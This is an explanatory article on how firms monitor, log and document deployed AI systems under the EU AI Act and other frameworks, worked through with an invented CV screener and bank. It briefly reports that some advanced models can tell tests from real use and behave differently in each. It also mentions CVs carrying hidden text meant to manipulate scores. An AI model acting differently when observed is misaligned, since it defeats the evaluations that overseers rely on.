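# Organisational capacity for continuous monitoring and documentation of deployed AI systems

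## What it means to monitor and document an AI system in use

Monitoring an AI system means measuring it repeatedly while it is in use to find out whether it still does what people rely on it to do. Documenting it means keeping a written account of the system up to date as it changes. Both need an organisation behind them, because someone has to choose the measurements, pay for them, read them and act on them. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require parts of this work, but a firm with no legal duty would still want to know if its system had started wrongly rejecting people.

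An AI system consists of a model, which is the part that learned from data, and the software, data feeds, tools and human procedures around it. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out that the model is commonly a small part of the system, while data dependencies, configuration and the software that uses the outputs account for much of the risk. Monitoring only the model would therefore miss much of that risk.

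Providers and deployers share the work of monitoring and documenting an AI system in use. A provider is an organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work.

### A company and a bank

Two invented organisations serve as examples here. The first is a software company with 40 staff and revenue of €4 million. Its only product is a system that scores job applicants' CVs, at a rate of 2,000 applications a month. The second is the company's main customer, a bank with 20,000 staff and revenue of €4 billion. The bank uses 20 AI systems, one of which scores 100,000 loan applications a month.

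The company is the provider of the CV screener, and the bank is a deployer. The bank has 500 times the staff and 1,000 times the revenue, but a badly scored CV is a problem for both. The company's product has failed, and the bank may have lost a good candidate without finding out.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Suppose the company tested its screener before selling it, by running it on a set of cases in a controlled setting and counting the mistakes. Such a test is worth doing, but it often predicts performance in real use poorly. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, the work of more than a hundred experts, for this finding.

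One problem is that real inputs differ from test inputs. Harvey (2026) notes in *Sharp focus* that a medical AI model that did well in testing at one hospital may do worse at another, because the patients and data differ from those it learned from, and that the decline can go unnoticed for months. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* reports that performance also falls in unfamiliar languages and cultural settings. If the company tested its screener on English CVs and the bank then opens an office in Lisbon, the test results don't show how well the screener handles Portuguese CVs.

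Tests are also small, so they can miss rare faults. Suppose a fault strikes one application in 1,000, at random. A test on 500 applications has about a 61 per cent chance (0.999^500) of missing it. In use, the fault would occur about twice a month in the CV screener and about 100 times a month in a loan system with the same fault rate.

Systems built on language models add a difficulty that older software mostly lacks, which is that the same input can give different outputs. Such a model usually picks its words partly by chance, so a CV that scores 71 on Monday might score 64 on Tuesday with nothing altered in between. One pass through a test set therefore records one draw from a range of possible behaviour. (A conventional loan-scoring formula does not have this trouble. The same figures go in and the same score comes out.)

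After an AI system is deployed, both the system and the conditions around it change. The provider, or a supplier further up the chain, swaps in a newer model. Recruiters who checked every score in January simply trust them by June. Applicants start writing their CVs with AI tools, and the CVs begin to resemble one another. Interest rates rise, and borrowers who would have repaid last year fall behind.

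The changes in CVs and in borrowers are examples of drift, which is a change over time in a system's inputs or in how its outputs relate to the right answers. Either change can happen without the other. The CVs may look quite different without the scores getting any worse, and borrowers may have become riskier even though their loan applications look the same as before. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but Naveed and colleagues warn that detectable drift does not by itself demonstrate a loss of performance.

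Some advanced models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the same expert report. A loan-scoring formula cannot do this, but a firm that builds its product on somebody else's general-purpose model has to allow for the possibility.

These failures need not set off an ordinary alarm. Software firms have long monitored whether a service is running, fast and free of error messages, but an AI system can pass all three checks while its outputs get worse. Researchers call this silent failure. The screener still returns a score for every CV, but the scores are less reliable than they were.

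### Logs, right answers and the file

To notice a silent failure, an organisation needs something to look at and something to compare it with.

Monitoring draws mostly on the log, an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system received, did and produced. An entry for a CV screener might hold the time, a reference to the CV, the model version and the score. With a year of such entries, the company using it could show, for example, that average scores fell in March and that the fall began on the day of an update.

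Showing that the new scores are wrong requires ground truth, the correct answer used to judge an output, and this is often late or missing. The bank learns only after months or years whether a borrower repays. It never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot count the good loans it turned down. For CVs, there is hardly any fact to wait for. The closest substitute is the opinion of an experienced recruiter who reads the CV without seeing the score, and two such recruiters may disagree.

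Naveed and colleagues found 15 sources that report this problem and eight that address it. The usual remedy is a stand-in measure, such as how users behave after they get an output. How far these measures can be trusted remains an open problem.

The comparison also needs a starting point, which technical documentation provides. This is the maintained file that describes a system's purpose, design, data, tests, limits and monitoring plan. Software writes the log, but people write most of this file, and it goes out of date as soon as one of them changes the system and forgets to record the change.

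*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes monitoring after release as, in part, a comparison of real outcomes with earlier risk analyses. Suppose recruiters now agree with a CV-screening system on 84 per cent of a sample of CVs. If the system's documentation records 85 per cent agreement at release, there is little cause for concern, but if it records 93 per cent, someone should investigate the drop. An organisation that has lost its earlier analysis, or let it go out of date, can still collect measurements but will struggle to tell which of them indicate a problem.

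### NIST's map of the field

The field does not yet have an agreed method. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful overview of what practitioners and researchers find difficult about the work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it in March 2026 as report AI 800-4.

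The Center held three online workshops in April and May 2025. Staff from at least ten federal agencies took part, along with about 200 outside experts from universities and industry. The appendix lists headcounts of 33, 26 and 157, which add up to 216, but it gives the total as more than 250. Meanwhile, the team reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and following citations and participants' suggestions until it had 87. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop remarks by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

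Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The participants were not a representative sample of firms. The report is good evidence that certain difficulties exist, but weak evidence of how common each one is. It focuses more on generative AI (systems that produce text or images), although it describes the concepts as relevant to other kinds of AI.

Its definition of monitoring covers any type of measurement, "potentially 'continuous'", made once a system is at least partly in operation. This includes tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering. The definition covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, so it excludes a survey of how many banks have adopted AI. A single measurement would meet the definition but would not detect change, so in practice monitoring means measuring repeatedly.

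Rao and colleagues divide the work into six categories. The questions in the table paraphrase theirs, and the measurements are examples for the invented company and bank.

| Category | Question | One possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of a monthly sample of CVs on which an experienced recruiter agrees with the score |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Share of loan applications that get a score within two seconds |
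| Human factors | Is the system of high quality and transparent to the people who deal with it? | Share of cases in which recruiters overrule the score |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Number of CVs per month with hidden text meant to manipulate the score |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws, standards and policies? | Pass rate of women's applications divided by the pass rate of men's |
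| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Loan approval rate in each district, year by year |

The report acknowledges that these categories overlap. A widening gap between men's and women's pass rates belongs under compliance because discrimination law applies to hiring, but it may also be the first sign that the screener has stopped working as intended. Some measurements also need careful interpretation. Recruiters may almost never overrule the score because the system is excellent or because they have stopped reading CVs.

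That second possibility seems to concern practitioners more than researchers. Human factors made up a larger share of the remarks at the workshops than of the content of the papers, while security made up a larger share of the papers. Rao and colleagues read this, together with the long list of difficulties under human factors, as a possible sign that the topic has had too little study.

The kind of difficulty also varied. People mostly had an idea of what to measure for functionality and wanted better methods, but they were unsure what to measure for compliance. The six headings also don't specify what to monitor in a particular system. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. If the bank filled in the table for each of its 20 systems, the entries could differ every time.

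### What an organisation needs in order to do it

Organisational capacity is the ability to keep monitoring and documenting an AI system while it is in use. It has five parts: skilled people, tools, money, access to information and authority to act. Detection software supplies only the tools. Naveed and colleagues argue that monitoring also depends on clearly assigned responsibilities, knowledge of the context, a way to escalate problems and the organisation's ability to act on what it finds. Thirty of their sources report organisational and skill gaps. Only the difficulty of tracing a fault to its cause was reported more often, in 31 sources.

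An organisation without the right people measures the wrong things and feels safe. A participant in the NIST workshops warned of "blind spots and overconfidence" where experts are too few. Organisations can also lose expertise they already have. Green (2026), in *Why insurance AI pilots stall after deployment*, describes promising insurance projects that fail once the data scientists move on and nobody owns the monitoring, updates or support. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that firms which replace too many people with AI may keep up their output but lose the ability to recover when something new goes wrong, because few who remain know why the system is built as it is. The same could happen with the CV screener. If only one engineer knows why it ignores gaps in employment, and that engineer resigns, the next person may mistake this for a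 fault and change it.

Tools matter most where volume is high. A recruiter can read a sample of the company's 2,000 CVs, but the bank receives 100,000 loan applications a month, too many for anyone to read. Without software that collects logs and computes measurements, it would be relying on complaints. But there is little evidence that these tools work, so buying one does not ensure effective monitoring. Of the 78 sources in which Naveed and colleagues found a monitoring approach or product, 45 offered no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

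An organisation's budget limits what its monitoring can detect. Suppose a company pays a recruiter to check 50 CVs a month, and the recruiter agrees with the AI system on 90 per cent of them. The margin of error is about eight percentage points, so a real fall to 85 per cent would be hard to distinguish from chance. Checking 400 CVs reduces the margin to about three points but costs eight times as much. A firm that cannot afford this still formally has a monitoring programme, but it will detect only the worst failures.

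The information needed for monitoring is split between organisations. The company knows when it changed the model, while the bank knows whom it hired and how they turned out, so neither can judge the screener properly alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists three sorts of data used to monitor the most advanced systems: how a model has been built into products and used, how people use each application, and what impacts and incidents followed. A provider rarely holds all three.

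The UK's Financial Conduct Authority engaged with around 140 financial firms during 2025 and found that assessing whether suppliers' AI fits a firm's own risk framework is a "challenge", according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). This becomes harder as a product uses more outside components. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) adds that accountability becomes more diffuse when firms assemble systems from other firms' models, datasets and services.

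The last requirement is authority, which costs little and is easy to forget. An analyst may have the skill, dashboard, budget and logs needed to spot that the screener is failing, and still be unable to do anything except write an email. "If anything is found, who can act on it?" asked a participant at one of the workshops. Acting might mean repairing a data feed, going back to the previous model, sending doubtful cases to a person, or switching the system off, and each of these inconveniences somebody. At the company, the analyst may sit a few desks from the founder, who can withdraw the screener within hours. At the bank, the recruiters who notice the odd scores may have to persuade both the IT department, which controls the connection, and the purchasing department, which holds the contract, while the screener continues to score applicants.

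## Establishing what must be monitored, recorded and reported

An organisation can only monitor the AI systems it knows about, so it starts with an AI inventory, a list of the AI systems it uses or supplies, with an owner and a risk level for each. The bank has to search for its systems. The company can quickly list its one product, but its staff probably use other firms' AI tools as well.

### Finding the systems

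Suppose the bank begins with entries for the 14 of its 20 systems that its IT department approved, including the CV screener and the loan-scoring system. The other six never went through that approval.

Three of the six are AI features inside software the bank already had. For example, the supplier of its complaints software added automatic summaries in a routine update. The bank bought nothing new, so the change doesn't appear in its purchasing records. The bank has to ask its suppliers which products now use AI, and require them by contract to announce new AI features in advance. It should also check the settings itself, because a supplier may describe the product as sold, without an optional feature that an administrator has switched on. A bank of this size may have hundreds of suppliers, so it makes sense to start with those whose software affects pay, hiring or lending.

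Two more are chatbots that staff use through personal accounts, a practice often called shadow AI. A recruiter who is short of time pastes 30 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five. The bank has no contract with the chatbot's provider, keeps no log of the exchange and will not be told when the model changes. Expense claims may show who pays for a subscription, and network records may show visits to well-known AI sites, but neither will reveal a recruiter using a chatbot on their own phone.

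To find out which unapproved AI tools staff use, the bank has to ask them. An anonymous survey will probably work better than a talk with a manager, since people who expect a reprimand have a reason to deny using such tools. A ban alone may only move the use from office computers to phones. An approved tool that does the same job gives staff a reason to switch and lets the bank log its use.

Ignoring such use can also change the bank's legal position. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the EU AI Act, marks up this year's amendments. Under Article 25, an organisation takes on a provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. Sorting job applicants is a high-risk use, so a bank that knowingly lets recruiters rank candidates with an ordinary chatbot could become the provider of a high-risk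 system and have to write technical documentation for a model it knows little about. The legal consequences are less clear if the recruiter was acting against the bank's instructions.

The remaining system is an agent, an AI system that carries out actions as well as producing text. It reads invoices and submits payment requests. An employee built it from tools the bank had already approved, so it would not appear in purchasing records. But an agent can act only if somebody has given it access, usually through an account or a digital key. The bank can find many of its agents by listing every account and key that doesn't belong to a person and asking who is responsible for each. This check will miss an agent that uses its creator's own login. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the Act's rules for AI systems also apply to agents, so agents belong in the same inventory.

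### What each entry records

An entry should let a stranger work out who is responsible for the system, whom it affects and which rules apply. For the CV screener, the bank might record that it scores about 1,500 of the 2,000 applications that the supplier's product handles each month, and that recruiters read the highest-scoring CVs first. The entry would also give the supplier's name and an emergency contact, the kinds of personal data involved, and the underlying model if the supplier will disclose it. The owner should be a named person, because people in a department can easily leave a problem for somebody else.

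Some fields are included mainly because legal duties depend on them. The entry should state whether the bank is the provider, the deployer or both. If the bank built its own loan-scoring system, it is both. The entry should also state who controls the logs, because whoever controls them has the duty to keep them. It should give the date the system went into use and the date of every major design change, because whether the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to an older system can depend on these dates.

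The Act doesn't oblige a private deployer to keep an inventory of its AI systems. The European Commission also notes that the Act doesn't require a particular form of internal governance or an "AI officer". Still, a bank with 20 systems probably couldn't meet duties that vary by system without an inventory.

### Ranking the entries by risk

The bank can't watch all 20 systems equally closely. One way to rank them is to estimate how many wrong outputs each produces in a month, how many of those go uncaught, and how much harm each uncaught error does. The figures below are invented, and the harm weights run from 1 (an annoyance) to 10 (a lost job or loan).

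| System | Outputs a month | Wrong | Wrong and uncaught | Harm weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan scoring | 100,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 5,000 |
| CV screening | 1,500 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Complaint summaries | 40,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 1 | 200 |

Loan scoring ranks first by a wide margin. The complaint summaries rank last even though they contain the most errors, because staff catch most of the errors and the rest do little damage.

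The ranking of the other two is less certain. If a bad summary sometimes leads the bank to overlook a report of fraud, a harm weight of 3 might be fairer, and the summaries would then score 600, more than the CV screener. The error rates are also guesses, at least until monitoring begins. Nor does the score show who is affected by the errors, and wrongly rejecting fifty applicants is more serious if nearly all of them are women.

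For these reasons the bank shouldn't rely on the scores alone. A sensible rule is to put any system that helps decide on people's jobs, credit or health at the top level whatever its score, and to treat a system with an unknown error rate as risky until somebody measures it. The bank can then rank the other systems by score.

The AI Act has its own ranking, which the bank must also apply. It bans a few practices, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, and requires that users of some others, such as chatbots, be told they are dealing with AI. Most systems fall outside these groups. The European Commission cites an estimate, made when it was preparing the Act, that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements under it. The CV screener and the loan-scoring system are both high-risk because recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness are on the Act's list of sensitive uses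 (Annex III).

### When the EU duties begin

The AI Act is binding law, and its high-risk duties apply to firms of every size, though smaller firms may meet some of them in a simpler form. Most of these duties have not started yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. According to its preamble, technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

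The regulation's operative text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves the start of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (those listed in Annex III) from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

A system already on the market before its compliance date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) If the company is already selling its screener in November 2027 and never alters it, the high-risk rules would not apply to it. But a firm that builds on another company's language model may have to switch to a newer model every year or so, which could well count as a significant change, so the company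 would be unwise to plan on the exemption.

Post-market monitoring and incident reporting are in a separate chapter of the Act, which the amendment did not postpone. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* accordingly gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reports. But both duties apply only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Neither duty therefore seems to have practical effect before then, though the amended text does not explicitly settle this.

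### Monitoring, logs and documentation under the AI Act

The amending regulation changed Article 11 on technical documentation and Article 72 on post-market monitoring. It did not change Articles 12, 18, 19, 26 or 73, which cover the other duties described here.

Post-market monitoring is the provider's duty to collect, document and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. The data must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The current consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 72* sets no sample size, frequency or threshold, and requires only that the monitoring be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The company could check 50 CVs a month rather than 400, but it should be ready to explain why the resulting margin of error of eight percentage points is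 good enough.

The monitoring must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The European Commission's proposed amendments would have dropped the harmonised plan to give businesses more flexibility. The final text keeps the plan and requires the Commission to adopt guidance on it, with a template, by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties start for stand-alone systems. If the company waits for the template and then checks 50 CVs a month, it will have checked only 150 by the start date, a small baseline for later comparisons. It would do better to start measuring now and move its plan into the template later.

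Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other high-risk systems, such as a CV screener, the company has to work out what to log, and a log that left out the model version would serve the article's purposes badly.

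Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, of at least six months. Data-protection law may require a different period, since the logs contain personal data. Six months is too short for some kinds of monitoring. For example, a bank that deletes its loan-scoring log after six months loses the entries before it learns which borrowers repaid. It needs to keep at least the scores and model versions for longer, and to have a justification under data-protection law for doing so.

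The provider must keep technical documentation for much longer. Article 11 requires the provider to write it before putting the system on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents, which include the system's risk management and the changes made during its life. Article 18 requires the provider to keep this documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, so if the company releases a new screener in February 2028, it must be able to produce the documentation until February 2038. A firm with 40 staff may not exist by then, and the Act lets each member state decide how the documents stay available if a provider goes bankrupt or closes.

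The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the bank has reason to think using the screener as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the company and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must also tell job applicants that a high-risk AI system is involved in decisions about them.

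The deployer's duty depends on the instructions, so weak instructions lead to weak monitoring. If the company writes only "review results regularly" in its manual, the bank can comply without learning much.

A financial institution that complies with the governance rules in EU financial-services law counts as having met the monitoring duty in Article 26. The provision mentions only monitoring, so a cautious bank would assume that it still has to suspend a dangerous system and report problems. It also has to check that its existing governance covers the screener, since financial controls tend to focus on lending and trading and could easily leave out a recruitment tool.

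Some deployers don't realise that they have duties under the EU AI Act. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article by a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act, describes a common belief that compliance is the vendor's job. It argues that a deployer will need evidence of how it uses, monitors and logs each system and how it escalates problems. One adviser's experience with clients can't show how widespread the belief is, but the belief fits how organisations usually buy software.

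### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator responsible for enforcing product rules, in the member state where it happened. A serious incident is a failure that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
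- a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that the AI system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. This limit falls to ten days if somebody has died, and to two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach that harms people's shared interests in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

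For a CV screener, it is hard to tell when a fault becomes a serious incident. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting such incidents by August 2025. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) came out for consultation the following month, and its details may change in a final version. The draft treats a system as malfunctioning if it falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. If the documentation states 93 per cent agreement with recruiters, a drop to 84 per cent could therefore be a malfunction. But a malfunction is reportable only if it leads to one of the four harms, and the draft limits reportable breaches of fundamental rights to significant, large-scale ones. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. An unfairly low score for a single good applicant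 would probably not be reportable.

Suppose an analyst at the bank establishes on Friday 3 March 2028 that the screener has been rejecting qualified women because of career breaks. The bank must inform the company immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft's interpretation. If the company learns of the problem on Saturday 4 March, it must report it no later than Sunday 19 March. If the incident also counts as a widespread infringement, the deadline is Monday 6 March.

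The company might have a day less than this, because Article 73 counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. The draft guidance names only the provider where it sets out the time limits, but its passage on critical infrastructure counts the two days from when the "provider/deployer" became aware. If the period starts when the bank became aware, the 15 days end on 18 March. Counting from the earlier date is safest.

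The duty to report can also shift from the company to the bank. Under the draft, if the company doesn't answer within 24 hours, the bank should treat it as unreachable and take on the provider's obligations itself. If nobody at a small firm reads messages between Friday evening and Monday morning, its largest customer could have to file the report.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Under the draft, such alterations include software updates and changes to log files, so an engineer who fixes the fault before the authorities are informed could breach this rule.

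These deadlines start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, and an organisation that measures nothing may never become aware of one. Monitoring duties are meant to close that gap, which is one reason a regulator would want to see monitoring results as well as incident reports.

### Rules and standards outside the AI Act

Other frameworks include similar provisions but differ in legal force. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It binds US federal agencies but does not bind companies directly. Agencies must inventory their AI uses every year. They must also meet minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. These practices include testing before use, an impact assessment and continuing monitoring. An agency that can't meet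 them must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. If the company sold its screener to a US agency, the contract would probably include these requirements.

US bank supervisors publish guidance on model risk, which is the risk of losses and bad decisions when a model is wrong or people misuse it. The guidance sets out what supervisors expect but is not law. In April 2026, the supervisors replaced the original 2011 version, SR 11-7, with revised guidance that still covers the inventory of models, independent validation and ongoing monitoring, including comparing a model's predictions with actual outcomes. It would suit the bank's loan-scoring system well if the bank lent in the United States. But the revised guidance excludes generative AI and agents, so a bank that followed only this guidance would have no specific instructions for its newest systems.

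ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. To follow it, the organisation must decide what to monitor, how and when, and keep evidence of the results. An outside auditor can certify compliance, and a customer such as the bank may demand a certificate before buying. The certificate covers the organisation's management procedures, but the AI Act also sets requirements for each high-risk system, so the company could hold a valid certificate and still sell a screener that breaks the Act.

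### The duties for the CV screener

The table applies the AI Act's duties to the CV screener, assuming the company releases it or significantly changes its design after 2 December 2027.

| Duty | Record that proves it | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out post-market monitoring under a written plan (Article 72) | The plan, dated results and the company's analysis of them | Company |
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | A description of what the log records, with sample entries | Company |
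| Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | The stored logs and the rule for deleting them | Whichever controls the logs |
| Write the technical documentation and keep it up to date (Article 11, Annex IV) | The current file and its version history | Company |
| Keep the documentation for ten years (Article 18) | Dated archive copies | Company |
| Monitor the screener in use (Article 26) | Dated checks and the name of the person responsible, or evidence of compliance with financial-services governance rules | Bank |
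| Suspend use and give notice if a risk appears (Article 26) | The time of suspension and copies of the notices | Bank |
| Inform the company of a serious incident (Article 26) | A time-stamped message and the company's reply | Bank |
| Report a serious incident to the authority (Article 73) | The report, with the times of awareness and submission | Company, or the bank if it cannot reach the company |

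The third row depends on how the company delivers its product. If the screener runs on the company's servers, the company probably controls the logs, and the bank may hold only the scores it has copied into its recruitment software. The bank's contract should then give it access to the logs, because otherwise it could not read the records it needs to investigate a suspected fault. Article 72 refers to performance data that deployers may supply, but Article 26 requires them to inform the provider only "where relevant". If the company wants monthly data on how often the bank's recruiters overrule the score, it should put that in the contract too.

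## Building the monitoring: logs, measurements and alerts

Once an organisation knows which systems to watch, it has to turn their daily activity into a few numbers. It uses each system's log to work out a baseline, which is the normal value of a measurement, and then repeats the measurement at intervals. When a result crosses the alert threshold, someone gets a message. The log deserves the most care, because the organisation cannot go back and record activity that the system did not log.

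### What to log

What belongs in a log depends on how the system can fail. A loan-scoring model turns a fixed set of inputs into a number, a chatbot produces free text, and an agent takes actions.

| System | What an entry should hold | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | Time, case reference, model version, input values, score, cut-off, final decision, any change made by staff | Whether the scores changed, or only the cut-off |
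| Chatbot | Time, conversation reference, model version, settings, standing instructions, user's message, documents fetched, answer, user's rating | Whether the model or its source material was wrong |
| Agent | The chatbot's fields, plus every action tried, its result, the permission used, any human approval and any retries | Which step failed, and what somebody now has to undo |

For a predictive model, the log should hold the values the model received, which may differ from those on the application form. Suppose a data feed to the bank's loan-scoring system switches from yearly to monthly income. The form still shows €36,000, but the model receives €3,000 and gives the applicant a lower score. Staff checking a log of the forms would not see the error.

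A chatbot's answer also depends on the documents it fetches and the version of the model. If the bank's chatbot quotes last year's mortgage fee, the model may have misread a current page or correctly read an old one, and the bank can tell which only if it logged the fetched documents. The bank should also record the model version that the supplier reports with each answer, since the same product name may refer to a newer model than it did a month ago.

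An agent's log needs an entry for every step. The bank's invoice agent reads an invoice, looks up the supplier and submits a payment request. If the money goes to the wrong account, a log that only reads "payment submitted" doesn't show which step went wrong.

Hyperscribe, a medical agent that listens to consultations and updates patients' records, is a good example of logging by step. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent transcribes the audio, turns the transcript into instructions, fills in the details of each instruction, and issues commands to the record. The log labels every call to a language model with the stage it belongs to. When audit logging is switched on, it also keeps the prompt, the response, the timing and the model's settings.

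One clinician complained that the agent had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team traced the fault to vague wording about speakers in the second stage's prompt, and rewrote that prompt without changing the other stages. Without the stage labels, the team would have had to search all four stages. The team also changed its transcription service, and complaints of this kind fell to two. This is weak evidence that the fix worked, because there were only eight such complaints in three months and several authors work for the company that makes Hyperscribe.

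Experiments by Shah and colleagues also show why logs should include retries. In 6.6 per cent of attempts to write a note, at least one error occurred, but automatic retries brought the completion rate to 99.6 per cent. Someone who saw only the finished notes would miss most of these errors. If the error rate tripled, they might notice only that the service was slower.

### Joining the logs

A loan application may pass through a web form, a credit agency's data feed, the scoring model and the software staff use to handle cases. Each component writes its own log, often with its own reference number for the application. Rao and colleagues list this kind of fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring.

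The usual remedy is to create one identifier when a request arrives and pass it to every component, which writes it into its log entries. An analyst can then search for the identifier and read the request's whole path in order, provided the components' clocks agree.

The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes a common format for such records. It calls one operation, such as a call to a model, a "span", and the linked spans of one request a "trace". Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models, and a companion document covers agents. The conventions for model calls still had the status "Development" in April 2026, so a firm that adopts them should note which version it used. Because an agent may work through many requests in one session, Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, also requires an identifier that groups all the traces of one conversation.

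The organisations involved also have to use the same identifiers. The company knows how the screener scored an applicant, and the bank knows whether it hired that person. They can compare the two only if both keep the same code for the applicant. For loans, the bank has to keep the code until the borrower repays or defaults.

### Detailed logs and privacy

A joined log is valuable because it shows everything about a case, which also makes it risky to hold. A year of full logs from the company's screener would contain 24,000 CVs, each with a judgement of the applicant, and a thief or a curious employee could misuse them.

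Removing the names may not be enough to protect users' privacy. According to research on AI agents cited by Rao and colleagues, timestamps and details of activity could let an outsider identify a user even when the user's identifier reveals nothing. They also cite a study of chatbot conversations in which tools for detecting personal data mostly missed the sensitive content of sexually explicit chats.

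An organisation can store less, but each way of doing so reduces its ability to investigate. The simplest is sampling. The company could keep the full text of 400 randomly chosen CVs a month, and only the score, time, model version and reference for the other 1,600. That is enough to estimate accuracy, but if a rare fault affects two CVs in a month, there is a 64 per cent chance (0.8²) that neither is in the sample. The company could also keep the text of every CV that draws a complaint, as long as it leaves CVs kept for this reason out of its accuracy estimate, since their scores are likely to be less accurate than average.

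Redaction means deleting or masking personal details before storage, which can also remove evidence of faults in the system. If the screener marks women down for career breaks, reviewers can't detect this from a log that omits sex or employment dates. It may be better to keep these details in a separate file that few people can open, linked to the log by a code.

Aggregation replaces individual entries with summary figures, such as the number of CVs scored each day and their average score. These figures are safer to share and take little storage, but nobody can use them to review an individual case. They can also reveal a person's data when they cover very few people. If the Lisbon office had one applicant on Tuesday, its average score for that day is that person's score.

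The last option is to delete the details early, for example by deleting the stored CVs after 90 days and keeping the scores for longer. This may conflict with the AI Act, which requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months but doesn't specify whether a CV screener's log has to include the CV. A company that deletes CVs sooner should be ready to explain how it would trace a fault without them.

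An organisation will probably combine these. It could keep a short record of every case for a long time and a full record of a random sample for a short time, which would support most of the measurements that follow.

OpenTelemetry's format can include the content of messages, but users have to switch this on, according to TrueFoundry's *opentelemetry genai semantic conventions*, a software vendor's guide. This default is sensible for privacy. However, a firm that installs the tool without checking the settings may find, when it receives its first serious complaint, that it has recorded the time and length of every answer but none of the text.

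### Baselines and thresholds

Suppose the screener's average score was 61 in its first three months of use. The company uses that as the baseline and sets an alert threshold of 57. When the average for June is 55, an analyst gets an alert.

Results from tests before release make a poor baseline because live inputs often look different, so it is better to measure again in the first weeks of real use. The baseline should then stay fixed until there is a reason to change it, such as a new model. If a company compared each month only with the month before, accuracy could slide from 95 to 94.5 to 94 per cent without any single step looking unusual. Seasonal business is an exception, and a bank might do better to compare December's loan applications with those from the previous December.

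Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of accuracy threshold in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. One limits how far accuracy may fall below the baseline, and the other sets a minimum whatever the baseline. If a system starts at 95 per cent accuracy, with a permitted fall of two points and a minimum of 90 per cent, a drop to 91 per cent breaks the first limit but not the second. An organisation probably wants both, because the first would miss a system that was inadequate from the start, and the second would miss a large decline that stayed above the minimum.

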